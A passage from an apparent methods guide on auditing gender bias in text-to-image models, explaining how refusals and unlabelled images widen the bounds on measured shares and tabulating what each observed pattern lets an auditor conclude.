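
The width of the range equals the refusal rate, and generating more images doesn't narrow it. For Nano Banana 2 on the neutral requests in Dai and colleagues' benchmark, the range would be about 21 points wide. For DALL-E 3's images of people in *CuRe*, it would be about 67 points wide, which is too wide to be useful.

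The range in the example narrows from 30–55% to about 35–46% if we assume that the system refuses neither gender more than twice as often as the other. Requests that name a gender could help test this assumption, though the system may treat them differently from gender-neutral requests.

The same calculation works for people whose gender the labelling method can't determine. *T2I-BiasBench* labelled 24% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's doctors as men and gave 42% no gender label because masks and gowns hid them. The true share of men could be from 24% to 66%, yet this result received the best bias score in the study.

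### What each pattern allows an auditor to conclude

These conclusions assume that the differences are larger than their margins of error and that the labels are equally accurate in every condition.

| Observed pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Two systems show different people for the same prompt | The systems differ under the tested conditions. The cause is unknown. |
| The output changes when one measure is switched off on the same weights | That measure affects this model, given the other measures in place. |
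| The output stays the same when the measure is switched off | A large effect of that measure on this model and these prompts is unlikely. |
| The open model moves close to the hosted system on the rewritten prompts | The wording can produce most of the gap in the open model. The hosted model's own default is still unknown. |
| The open model barely changes on the rewritten prompts | The hosted model or its filters may explain the gap, or the open model may not follow the wording. |
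| Sibling models differ | The stage that separates them matters, together with anything else that changed at that stage. |
| Models retrained with and without a filter differ | The filter probably caused the change in this model, by altering its training data. |
| The output matches training images with similar captions | The training data could explain the output, but other causes remain possible. |
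| The other system's share lies within the refusal bounds | Refusals alone could explain the gap. |
| The other system's share lies clearly outside the refusal bounds | Refusals alone can't explain the gap. |
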